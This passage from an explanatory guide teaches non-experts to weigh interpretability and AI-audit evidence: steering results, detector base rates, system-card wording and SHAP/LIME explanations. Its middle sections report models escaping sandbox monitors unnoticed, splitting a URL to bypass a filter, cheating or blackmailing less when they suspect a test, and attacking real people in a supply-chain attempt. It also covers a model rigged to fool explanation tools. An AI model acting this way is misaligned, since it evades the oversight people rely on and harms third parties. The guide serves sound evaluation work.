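| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
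| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Telling the model what to do steered it more than five times as well as a sparse autoencoder did. For detection, a program that counted words, without using any data from inside the model, easily beat features chosen by their descriptions.

The last row shows that many of the detection failures came from bad descriptions. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose the feature, the autoencoder did about as well as counting words. Wu and colleagues accept that the descriptions were partly responsible. Their paper also introduced their own method, which scored 0.543 for steering, so they were not neutral in comparing the methods.

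In a partial reply from May 2026, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) replaced the AI-written descriptions with tags that people had attached to their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. A feature often active in posts tagged "baseball" got the label "baseball". With labels from several of the sites, steering with sparse autoencoders came close to the LoRA score in AxBench but still did worse than prompting.

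The claim that sparse autoencoders can't steer models is therefore out of date, but a company that wants to control a chatbot's answers still has no reason to choose these tools over a written prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features a form of "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful in research than in products. For example, it can confirm that a feature's label is right, which prompting can't do.

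### Were the examples typical or the best ones?

Jørgensen and Hansen got their better results partly by dropping labels with too few examples and features that seemed unlikely to steer well, then keeping the 50 best matches between features and labels. AxBench sampled its concepts from an existing index. The newer study therefore shows how well carefully chosen features can work, while AxBench is a better guide to what happens when someone picks a feature from the index by its description. Readers can tell the difference because both studies explain how they chose their cases, which product demonstrations rarely do.

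Picking out the best results can make even a random method look good. Korznikov and colleagues examined the best-scoring features from their partly random autoencoders and found one for "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". On a slide, it would look just like a feature from an ordinary autoencoder.

Such matches are easy to find when there are many features to search. Some of the autoencoders had 73,728 features. If one feature in a thousand fit a given concept well by luck, a researcher would have about 74 lucky matches to choose from. One way to reduce this problem is to choose the feature using one set of examples and test it on another. This catches matches that depend on quirks of the first set, but not a random feature that really does respond to the concept, so researchers still need the control.

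An average over all the features can also mislead. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose an autoencoder has 100,000 features, of which 99,000 each respond to a rare pair of words and are easy to describe. No one can interpret the other 1,000, which are always active and produce most of the autoencoder's output. The supplier can truthfully report that 99% of the features are interpretable, although people can't understand most of what is active at any moment. Smith and colleagues recommend also reporting an average that gives more weight to features that are active more often.

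*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda's commentary on the J-space research, shows how to present a striking example fairly. Nanda and two junior researchers noticed that Chinese phrases meaning "what does this mean" appeared in J-lens readings when the model Qwen 3.6 27B met an ambiguous sentence. They then gave it the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." The model normally spotted the pun, but when they suppressed the patterns for those phrases, it praised the nutritional value of eggs.

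According to the review, the researchers picked these answers by hand to illustrate the effect. They then collected 50 answers to each of six prompts and found that the model understood the context less often when the patterns were suppressed. They had also picked the six prompts by hand, choosing ones where the patterns were strong rather than ones where the edit had worked. Fifty answers to one prompt provide a lot of evidence about that prompt but little about others, so this is still a study of six cases. The review calls the results preliminary.

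Anthropic's post about the J-space leaves out the success rates for its swaps, but they are in the paper. A reader who sees only successes should look for the total number of attempts before concluding that the method always works or that someone is hiding its failures.

### What happened when others repeated the J-lens experiments

Nanda's team repeated Anthropic's main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The review reports that the core claims held up, and "independently replicated" would be a fair headline. The individual results were more mixed:

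- Swapping a pattern changed what the model said it was thinking of, but the effect was weak.
- Telling the model to think about something changed its J-lens readings, with moderate success.
- Experiments with several languages worked, both for reading patterns and for swapping them.
- A test of word associations scored poorly, but the team counted it as a success because relevant words still ranked much higher than others.
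- Experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed.

The two-step questions, like the one about the spider's legs, matter most because they provided some of Anthropic's best evidence. Swapping the unstated step also had some effect in Qwen, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Swapping the unstated step in Qwen may therefore have changed the answer directly. Anthropic had tested for this possibility in Claude and found evidence against it.

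Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, and that mistakes by the team or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain the failures on poetry and arithmetic. These explanations are reasonable, but the team came up with them after seeing the results, so they still need to be tested. The replication makes it much less likely that the J-lens works only because of some peculiarity of Claude, but it doesn't show that every finding about Claude applies to other models.

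A self-described beginner compared the J-lens with the older logit lens on GPT-2, a much older model from OpenAI, and the J-lens did worse. The test measured how well each method recovered the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The J-lens lost at all 11 layers tested in the small version of GPT-2. In the medium version, it lost at 22 of 23 layers and roughly tied at the other. It also did worse at predicting words up to five tokens ahead, which should have been its strength.

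The J-lens did better in one setting, where it came out ahead at 7 of the 11 layers, but its top guesses there were almost all commas, spaces and other common tokens, with only nine different ones across the 60 prompts. Common tokens are often right, so the method could score well without reading anything from the model. The tester found this by looking at the guesses themselves, which a reader with no technical training could also have done.

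The two versions of GPT-2 have 124 million and 355 million parameters. Qwen 3.6 27B has 27 billion, about 76 times as many as the larger GPT-2. A small model may do less multi-step reasoning before it answers, which would leave fewer unstated steps for the J-lens to find. But the models also differ in age, design and training, so the comparison can't show that size is the reason. To find out, researchers would have to run the same test on small and large models from one family. The J-lens did no better in the larger GPT-2 than in the smaller one.

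The tests also measured different things. The GPT-2 test measured recovery of the next token, which favours the logit lens because that lens applies the same step the model uses to choose the token. Earlier researchers had found that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2. Anthropic mainly wanted to find words that the model uses but doesn't say, and the GPT-2 test included no swaps. The GPT-2 result therefore gives little reason to reject the experiments on Claude, though it is a good reason not to assume that the J-lens will work on whatever model a supplier uses.

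### Questions for a researcher or supplier

A non-expert can ask the questions below in a meeting or put them in a tender. The answers and their figures are invented.

| Question | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if you run the method on an untrained network? | "We tried 20 random copies. They averaged 0.61, and the real model scored 0.90." | "You can see for yourself that the features make sense." |
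| What is the simplest method you compared it with? | "A probe trained on the same examples. It caught just as many known problems, but our tool also found two we hadn't thought to look for." | "Nothing else looks inside the model the way ours does." |
| How many cases did you try, and how did you choose them? | "We fixed a list of 200 prompts in advance. It worked on 118, and you can have the other 82." | "Let me show you another example." |
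| Who else has repeated the result, and on which model? | "A university team tried it on a smaller model. Reading the patterns worked, but changing them mostly didn't." | "It's been in all the major papers." |
| What result would have made you drop the claim? | "A score above 0.80 on the random copies." | "We've always been confident in it." |

Good answers are specific, and most include a weakness, because someone who has tested a method usually knows where it did badly. Someone who can't answer immediately may need to ask a colleague, so it is worth waiting a week before drawing any conclusion.

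A supplier may honestly answer that it hasn't run such a test, and how much that matters depends on the decision. A hospital that wants an alarm for a known fault can accept a probe without a random-network control if the probe has reliably caught that fault in new cases. It needs the control if the supplier also claims that the probe shows what the model "understands". A research funder may support a method that currently performs worse than every baseline, but a company should not buy it for immediate use.

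A test sometimes takes too much time or computing power to be worth running, but not always. Nanda's team built its J-lens for Qwen with 25 prompts, compared with Anthropic's thousand, and found that an AI coding agent could do most of the work. A rough version for a model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight high-end chips. Outsiders can't build one for a model whose parameters are secret, so a customer may have to ask the developer to run the test or give an independent evaluator access.

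Someone who dismisses a method should face the same questions. If an adviser says that sparse autoencoders "have been debunked", a decision maker can ask which task they failed at, which method beat them, and whether anyone has tried again with better labels. A good answer might be that prompting still steers models better than sparse autoencoders do, and that ordinary probes are better at detecting harmful requests. An adviser who says only that Google DeepMind gave up on sparse autoencoders omits that its researchers still found them useful for discovering problems they weren't looking for.

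## Turn accuracy figures into the odds that matter

A supplier can answer every question in the previous section well and still mislead a customer with a true number, such as a claim that its deception detector is "99% accurate". A bank that installs the detector wants to know how likely a flagged message is to be deceptive, and a regulator who reads a clean audit wants to know how likely the model is to have a serious fault anyway. The 99% figure alone doesn't give either probability, but anyone can calculate both with a few more numbers and some multiplication.

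### What an accuracy figure leaves out

The detection rate is the share of real problems that a method catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real problems. An accuracy figure combines all three. If 1 message in 10,000 is deceptive, a detector that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate.

Researchers more often report an AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Most detectors give each case a score, and whoever runs the detector chooses the score that triggers an alarm. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Some researchers write it as a percentage, which makes it easy to mistake for accuracy.

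The AUROC summarizes performance across every possible alarm setting, so two detectors with the same AUROC can behave very differently in use. For example, two detectors could both score 0.99. The first ranks 99% of the bad messages above every harmless message and the other 1% below them all, so its owner can catch 99% of the bad messages with no false alarms. The second ranks every bad message above 99% of the harmless ones but below the remaining 1%, so its owner can't catch any without also flagging that 1% of harmless messages. A customer should therefore ask for the detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate, measured on messages like its own.

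### When an alarm goes off

Suppose a company's chatbot receives a million messages, and 1 in 10,000 asks for help with fraud. That makes 100 bad messages and 999,900 harmless ones. A probe with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1% catches 95 of the bad messages and flags 9,999 of the harmless ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.9%, are real.

The general formula is Bayes' rule:

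chance that an alarm is real = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The top line gives the real alarms as a share of all messages, and the bottom line adds the false ones. A better detection rate hardly helps in this example. If the probe caught all 100 bad messages, only 1% of its alarms would be real. The false-alarm rate matters far more:

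| False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

The base rate matters just as much. If the company ran the original probe only on accounts it already suspected, where 1 message in 100 was bad, about half of the alarms would be real. So a supplier's figures from one customer may not apply to another, even when the probe works equally well for both.

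An alarm can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). At a false-alarm rate of 1%, automatic blocking would refuse 9,999 harmless messages to stop 95 bad ones. That makes sense only if letting one bad message through does at least 105 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one. This could be true of requests for help with a chemical weapon, but probably not of requests for help exaggerating an insurance claim.

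Reviewing alarms is gentler on customers but takes time. At five minutes per alarm, 10,094 alarms would take one person about 21 weeks. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the company would have about 195 alarms, which the same person could review in two days.

The original probe can still be useful even though 99% of its alarms are false. An alarm raises the chance that a message is bad from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 106, which can justify a second look. Suppose a slower check then confirms 90% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones. About 86 real and 100 false alarms remain, so nearly half are real. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If both react to the word "fraud", the second will confirm many of the first one's false alarms.

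Anthropic uses a sequence of checks like this. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, published with the models, describes probes for concerns such as dishonesty and reward hacking. The company ran them on every transcript during most of the later stages of training. Claude models then sorted and filtered the highest-scoring transcripts, and researchers read the most worrying ones.

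A first check can produce millions of alarms, as happened in a search of text rather than activations. In four incidents during cybersecurity tests, a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet, although the instructions described a simulation. Anthropic looked for similar cases by scanning transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and the first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed them and found the four known incidents but no others as severe.

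Only about one flagged transcript in 2.3 million was that serious, so the first scan would have been very poor evidence of wrongdoing. It was still a sensible way to choose what to review. Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but with so few incidents, a review that caught only half of them on average would still find all four about 6% of the time.

### When an audit finds nothing

A clean result calls for the same arithmetic in reverse. Suppose that before an audit, a regulator thinks a model has a 5% chance of a serious fault. The audit catches 60% of faulty models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. It's easiest to picture 1,000 models like this one:

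| | Audit flags a problem | Audit finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty models | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Sound models | 95 | 855 | 950 |

The audit finds nothing in 875 models, 20 of which are faulty, so a clean result leaves a 2.3% chance of a fault. The formula is:

chance of a fault after a clean result = b × (1 − d) / (b × (1 − d) + (1 − b) × (1 − f))

The audit has cut the regulator's estimate by about half, which is useful but far from conclusive. A flagged model has a 24% chance of being faulty, so the regulator has good reason to investigate but not to announce that the developer built a dangerous model.

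The next table varies the starting estimate and the detection rate. The audit always flags 10% of sound models.

| Chance of a fault before the audit | Detection rate | After a clean result | After a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 5% | 60% | 2.3% | 24% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.3% | 33% |
| 20% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| 20% | 95% | 1.4% | 70% |

A clean result is much stronger evidence that a model is sound if the audit catches 95% of faulty models. An audit that catches only 10% is worthless if it also flags 10% of sound models, however long its report is.

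Two reasonable people can read the same clean report and disagree because they started with different estimates. If one starts at 20% and the other at 5%, the first is still at 10% after the 60% audit, twice the other's estimate before it. They should discuss why their starting estimates were so far apart, because rereading the report won't settle the disagreement.

A second clean audit also adds less than people expect. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, it would reduce the chance from 2.3% to about 1%. But two teams that run the same tests tend to miss the same faults, and then the chance stays close to 2.3%.

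### Where the detection rate comes from

Measuring a detection rate requires cases where someone already knows whether a fault is present. For serious faults in AI models, researchers usually have to create those cases by training a model to have a known fault, which they then try to detect. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

In a well-known early result from April 2024, Anthropic built a detector for the sabotaged coding models that inserted vulnerabilities only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers used no examples of the bad code or of the trigger. They paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" and then with "yes", recorded the model's activations at the end of each version, and subtracted one set from the other. To score a new prompt, they measured how far its activations went in the direction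 of that difference.

The detector had an AUROC of 99.3% for picking out prompts that would lead to vulnerable code, before the model had written any. The same method didn't separate the prompts when the researchers applied it to the original Claude 2 model, which had no planted fault. But the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, and detectors built from questions that had an obviously true answer and nothing to do with danger scored up to 98.7%.

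Many different detectors worked because the planted fault stood out strongly in the model's middle layers. The researchers warned that this might be a side effect of how they had planted it, and that a natural fault might be much harder to see. A supplier that cites the 99.3% as the detection rate for deception in general is making two mistakes, because the figure is an AUROC rather than a detection rate, and it describes only one kind of artificial fault.

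Other researchers later suggested that these models were too simple a test. In later work, simple probes also failed to carry over to models that had learned to mislead people as an unintended result of ordinary training.

An audit game comes closer to a real investigation, because the auditors don't know what the fault is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the systems that score answers during training. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong. Three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, failed.

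Three out of four is a detection rate of 75%, but with so few teams the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The teams all examined the same faulty model, so we can't estimate a false-alarm rate from the game. The game does suggest that a regulator should ask what access the auditors had, because the formula may need a much lower detection rate for a team that could only chat with the model.

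Tests from 2026 have similar limits. When the J-lens showed "fraud" in the model trained to sabotage code, Anthropic also checked an unmodified model and found nothing similar. The comparison is useful, but it covers only one faulty model and one sound one.

Researchers can also estimate a detection rate from real cases that people found by hand. AISI did this for a monitor for cheating in its evaluations, and reported the results as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. The cases people find by hand are probably the more obvious ones, so a monitor may do worse on the rest.

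A real problem can go unnoticed in test results. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, from September 2026, describes an outside partner's test in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. In one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 used a weakness in the sandbox to retrieve files from outside it. The partner then searched its older results and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing in the same test, so it would have been wrong to count those earlier trials as clean. Anthropic rated the severity as low because the model hid nothing and altered nothing outside the test.

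Detection rates can also go out of date when models improve. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that many of the properties that help overseers catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises their work and notes that developers now typically use one AI agent to monitor another.

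凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, describes a test in which models tried to escape a simulated sandbox. The monitor could see their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

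Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so that is roughly 16% of all runs. AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The 45% depends on both how well the model escapes and how well it avoids notice, so it isn't the monitor's miss rate. Still, a company that relied on the results for older models would have underestimated how often a newer one could get past this kind of monitoring.

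The other two inputs, the false-alarm rate and the base rate, are no easier to find. A false-alarm rate measured on casual conversations may be far too low for a security firm, whose staff discuss attacks all day. Random sampling seldom helps to estimate the base rate of a rare problem. If 1 message in 10,000 is bad, a sample of 1,000 messages will contain no bad ones about nine times out of ten. Nobody has a reliable base rate for serious faults in whole models, so the 5% in the audit example is a judgement. It's still better to try several values than to leave the base rate out, because people who leave it out usually treat a detector's accuracy as the chance that its alarm is real.

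### When the model may suspect a test

Unlike smoke alarms, audits have the further problem that the model may respond to being tested. Evaluation awareness, a model's internal or stated recognition that it is probably in a test, can make a model with a serious fault look sound.

In one example, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the role of an email assistant. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down. Earlier Claude models had sometimes threatened to blackmail the executive, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. Before it wrote anything, though, the J-lens list contained "fake" and "fictional". When Anthropic suppressed the patterns for these and related words and ran the scenario again, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

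The experiment suggests that the model did well on this test partly because it treated the story as fiction. Anthropic's post doesn't report how often the threats occurred, and the edit may have changed more than the model's suspicion that it was being tested.

In Mythos 5, Anthropic's researchers suppressed three patterns related to evaluation awareness and, as a control, five unrelated patterns, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it. They used 200 scenarios, chosen to include many in which the model tended to say it was being tested. Suppressing one of the three patterns clearly reduced such remarks and increased misaligned behaviour. Suppressing the other two had smaller and less consistent effects.

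Anthropic describes the overall increase in several kinds of misaligned behaviour as modest. Mythos 5 mainly became more likely to accept claims of authority it couldn't verify and to bypass steps that required approval. Self-preservation and power-seeking stayed rare. Some of the unrelated edits changed misaligned behaviour by a similar amount, so part of the increase may come from editing the model at all. But those edits didn't consistently reduce its remarks about tests.

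Evaluation awareness is also hard to measure. Anthropic used probes, AI-written descriptions of the activations, and follow-up ratings. All three measures distinguished tests from real use and rose when a scenario looked more suspicious, but they agreed only weakly with one another. They may be detecting different kinds of awareness, or some may be unreliable. Researchers who say a model "knew it was in a test" in a certain share of conversations therefore need to explain how they measured it.

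According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, a much higher figure than most. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them a monitor was watching.

A model can consider the question, decide that it doesn't matter and behave exactly as it would anywhere else, so the 96% doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 concealed something in 96% of runs. Anthropic's own figure for the same model comes closer to measuring an effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports from the system card that 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, which means that internal readings connected the awareness to a specific choice. The figure was 36% for Opus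 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

cheema, who posted the analysis on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A choice can change for better or worse, or in a way that has nothing to do with safety. An auditor needs to know how much the rate of bad behaviour differs between models that suspect a test and models that don't.

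One way to find out is to tell a model about the test and see whether its behaviour changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating by Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but cheating by Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single task. Still, someone who had tested Fable 5.2 only with that line would have underestimated how often it cheats on the task without it almost fivefold.

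A good audit can lose much of its benefit when faulty models recognise the test and behave well throughout. If half of them do, an audit that would otherwise catch 95% of faulty models catches 47.5%. If the estimated chance of a fault was 5% before the audit, a clean result then leaves a 3% chance instead of 0.3%.

Experts can disagree about how large an allowance to make. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found newer models better behaved than Mythos 5 but disagreed about whether the reason was better training or awareness of the evaluation. The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from training, but much of it may not if it came from awareness.

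More realistic tests could help, but only up to a point. Anthropic notes that some scenarios are unavoidably suspicious because they offer a model an unusual chance to do harm. If real situations with such high stakes look just as suspicious to the model, its behaviour in the test may still be a fair guide. Anthropic doesn't have a reliable set of comparable real transcripts to check this.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens good results more than bad ones. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which spreads malicious code through software that other people use. Its targets were real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets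 were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer who dismisses a failed test because "the model knew it wasn't real" is relying on the model's judgement of what is real, which was wrong in this incident.

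### How system cards word the evidence

System cards are often the most detailed public account of a model's safety tests, and a few words in them can greatly change what a reader should conclude. The table gives examples from Anthropic's June and September 2026 cards.

| Wording | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring "did not surface any instance" of long-term strategic deception (September) | The monitoring flagged no such case | How many cases it would have missed |
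| The model is "internally associating its situation" with a concept (June) | A description of the activations mentioned the concept | Whether the model used the concept, or the description was wrong |
| Suppressing a pattern led to "a significant increase in misaligned behavior" (June) | The edit changed behaviour on the chosen scenarios | How often the model misbehaves in real use |
| "It is aware that these actions are transgressive" (June, summary) | Some internal evidence pointed that way in cases of bad behaviour | Whether "aware" is the right word, and how often this happens |

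The last example is stronger than the explanation later in the same document. To study what Mythos 5 represented internally, Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into short English descriptions. The company warns that the tool can hallucinate and says it doesn't treat the descriptions as "reliable readouts of the model's internal thoughts".

Sometimes a model's actions support the tool's description. In one test, the instructions for Mythos 5 ruled out direct internet access, and a filter blocked its first attempt. The model wrote that it would just check whether the network was reachable, then split a web address into pieces that the filter wouldn't recognise. The tool described this step as a "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". The split address alone is good evidence that the model was trying to evade the filter, so Anthropic can reasonably use the description as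 additional support. If the command had looked innocent, the same description would only be a reason to look more closely.

Low rates need as careful a reading as strong wording. In September Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 misrepresented its own work in 0.18% of a set of training episodes also used with earlier models. The company had built its detector to flag only clear-cut cases, which keeps false alarms low but leaves out subtler lies. The figure is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often one lies. Anthropic gives similar advice about its audit scores, which depend on the mix of scenarios it chose.

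A report of no cases means little without the number of cases examined. Anthropic checked Mythos 5 for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Another Claude model graded the transcripts, and researchers read the suspicious ones. They found no concerning instances in the 740 transcripts from the final model. As a rule of thumb, if nothing turns up in n independent cases, the true rate is probably below 3/n, here about 0.4%. That assumes the grader would have flagged every instance. If it flagged only 60% of them, the limit rises to about 0.7%.

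Such calculations apply only to situations the audit covered. Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots in its September audit, including very long tasks, several AI agents working together, and languages other than English. A company that plans to run a group of agents in Japanese for days at a time should assume a lower detection rate than one that wants an English chatbot.

When a developer publishes no detection rate, a reader can try a pessimistic value and an optimistic one. With a 5% starting estimate that the model is faulty and a 10% false-alarm rate, an audit that catches 30% of faulty models leaves a 3.9% chance of a fault after a clean result. One that catches 90% leaves 0.6%. If the decision would be the same at both figures, the reader can make it without the missing number. Otherwise, it is worth asking the developer what share of deliberately planted faults the audit found.

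## Judge an explanation of a single decision

Audits and detection rates describe how a model behaves over many cases, but a loan officer, recruiter or doctor usually has one case to decide, with the model's answer and an explanation of it. The explanation may be a ranked list of factors, some highlighted words or a paragraph of reasoning. It may not match how the model produced the answer, and even an accurate explanation can lead its reader to a worse decision.

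### How SHAP divides up a score

SHAP is based on a method that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among its players. In a loan decision, SHAP divides the score among the facts about the applicant.

Suppose a lender's model uses only income and debt. SHAP needs the score the model would give without knowing one or both of them. The model can't run with a blank, so the software fills the gap with values from a reference group, such as other applicants, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) describe in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. For one invented applicant, the scores are:

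| What the model knows | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither income nor debt | 50 |
| Income only | 70 |
| Debt only | 40 |
| Both | 45 |

The effect of each fact depends on which one the model learns first. If it learns the income first, the score rises from 50 to 70, and the debt then lowers it to 45. If it learns the debt first, the score falls from 50 to 40, and the income then raises it to 45. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

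income = (20 + 5) / 2 = +12.5

debt = (−25 − 10) / 2 = −17.5

The two values add up to −5, the difference between the starting score of 50 and the final score of 45. The method's main attraction is that it accounts for the whole difference. The calculation grows quickly with more facts. One public dataset of German loan applicants has 20 facts about each person, which makes just over a million combinations of known and unknown facts, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of these combinations.

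### What the numbers mean

The +12.5 is income's share of the difference in score between this applicant and the reference group. If the lender compared the applicant only with people it had approved, the starting score and both values would probably change. Two reports on the same decision by the same model can therefore give different numbers without either being wrong.

The average also hides how the two facts interact. Income added 20 points when the model didn't have the debt figure and 5 points when it did, so the average of 12.5 matches neither case. Some reports turn the values into percentages, which would make income 42% of this explanation and debt 58%. Those percentages wouldn't show the applicant that income had helped.

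Shapley values don't show how to change the outcome. Suppose the lender approves scores of 60 or more. The −17.5 for debt comes from comparing the applicant's debt with other people's debts, not with having no debt, so the applicant can't conclude that paying it off would raise the score from 45 to 62.5 and secure approval. Paying off half of it might add 15 points or none. Income counted in the applicant's favour, but a pay rise might still be the easiest way to reach 60.

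To advise the applicant, the lender has to rerun the model with a smaller debt or a larger income and check whether the decision changes. This produces a counterfactual explanation of the kind Wachter and colleagues proposed. But the explanation describes only the model, so it doesn't show that the applicant would be more likely to repay the loan with those changes.

### Why two methods can give different reasons

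LIME approaches the same decision differently. It makes many altered copies of the application, gets the model's score for each, and looks for a simple formula that gives similar scores. Copies that resemble the real application count for more:

error = sum of [closeness × (model's score − formula's score)²]

LIME looks for a formula that has a small error and uses few facts, then reports how much weight the formula gives each fact. Roughly, LIME describes how the score changes among applicants similar to this one, while SHAP divides the difference between this applicant's score and a reference group's average score among the facts, so the two can disagree even when both work as intended.

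For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-one said they had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy appear as a reason to refuse a loan in one explanation and as a reason to approve it in another. Nearly all said that the raw numbers from different methods aren't comparable, so they compared the top factors, their order and whether each one counted for or against the outcome.

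Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. On a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods agreed on the rank of fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed on about 95% of the most important regions. The methods tended to disagree more when there were more inputs or the model was more complex.

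A high agreement figure can mean little when there are few inputs. One of the datasets had seven facts about each criminal defendant, and the researchers compared the five that each method ranked highest. Any two lists of five from the same seven facts must share at least three, so the methods would score 60% even if they agreed as little as possible.

People who use these methods have no standard way to choose between conflicting results. In 86% of responses to an online study, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. A supplier could therefore choose whichever explanation looks best without anyone noticing. A deployer can prevent this by having the supplier name its method and reference group in advance, then run a second method on a sample of cases. If the two methods give different main reasons for a refusal, staff shouldn't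 present either one to the applicant as "the reason".

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This may make the models easier to explain, but if a developer has trained for agreement, that agreement is weaker evidence that the explanations are right.

### How a biased model can get an innocent explanation

A dishonest supplier could even design a model so that tools such as LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations of its decisions. These tools test a model on artificial cases, which often look different from real ones. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated on real cases but not on artificial ones. One sorted defendants into high and low risk by race alone, but the explanations didn't list race as an important factor for any defendant in the test.

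The experiment shows that such a deception is possible, not that any company has tried it. Researchers have since proposed defences, including one in *SHLIME* (2025). A regulator can also catch this kind of model without a better explanation tool, by counting its decisions by race. The model in the experiment labelled every Black defendant high risk and everyone else low risk, so a count would have exposed it.

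An explanation that shows no unfair reason for a decision is poor evidence that the model is fair, especially if the supplier produced the explanation. A regulator needs the model's decisions on real cases, and some assurance that the supplier will use the same model after approval.

### The case for a model that needs no explanation

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that organisations should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. A lender, for example, could use a points system short enough for staff to memorise and apply by hand. It would need no separate explanation, which could be wrong or manipulated.

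Whether a complex model is more accurate than a simple one depends on the task. Krishna and colleagues write that complex models are often more accurate, which is the usual objection to simple ones, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) cite evidence in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that simple models can be just as accurate. A lender with 20 facts about each applicant can build both kinds and compare their mistakes on past loans. If the simple model does as well, the lender has little reason to buy the complex one. A points system is much harder to build for X-rays, where the raw inputs are thousands of pixels.

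Another objection is that being able to read a model may not improve people's decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four experiments, in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but everyone saw the same predictions.

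People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they didn't follow its good predictions any more closely than the others. In the first experiment, people who saw a formula were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, which occurred on apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers suspected information overload, and when they added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, the difference almost disappeared.

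These results give reason to doubt that staff will catch a model's mistakes just because they can read its formula. They don't refute Rudin's argument, because a readable model still lets an auditor check the rules and an applicant challenge them, and the experiments tested neither.

### When the explanation is the model's own reasoning

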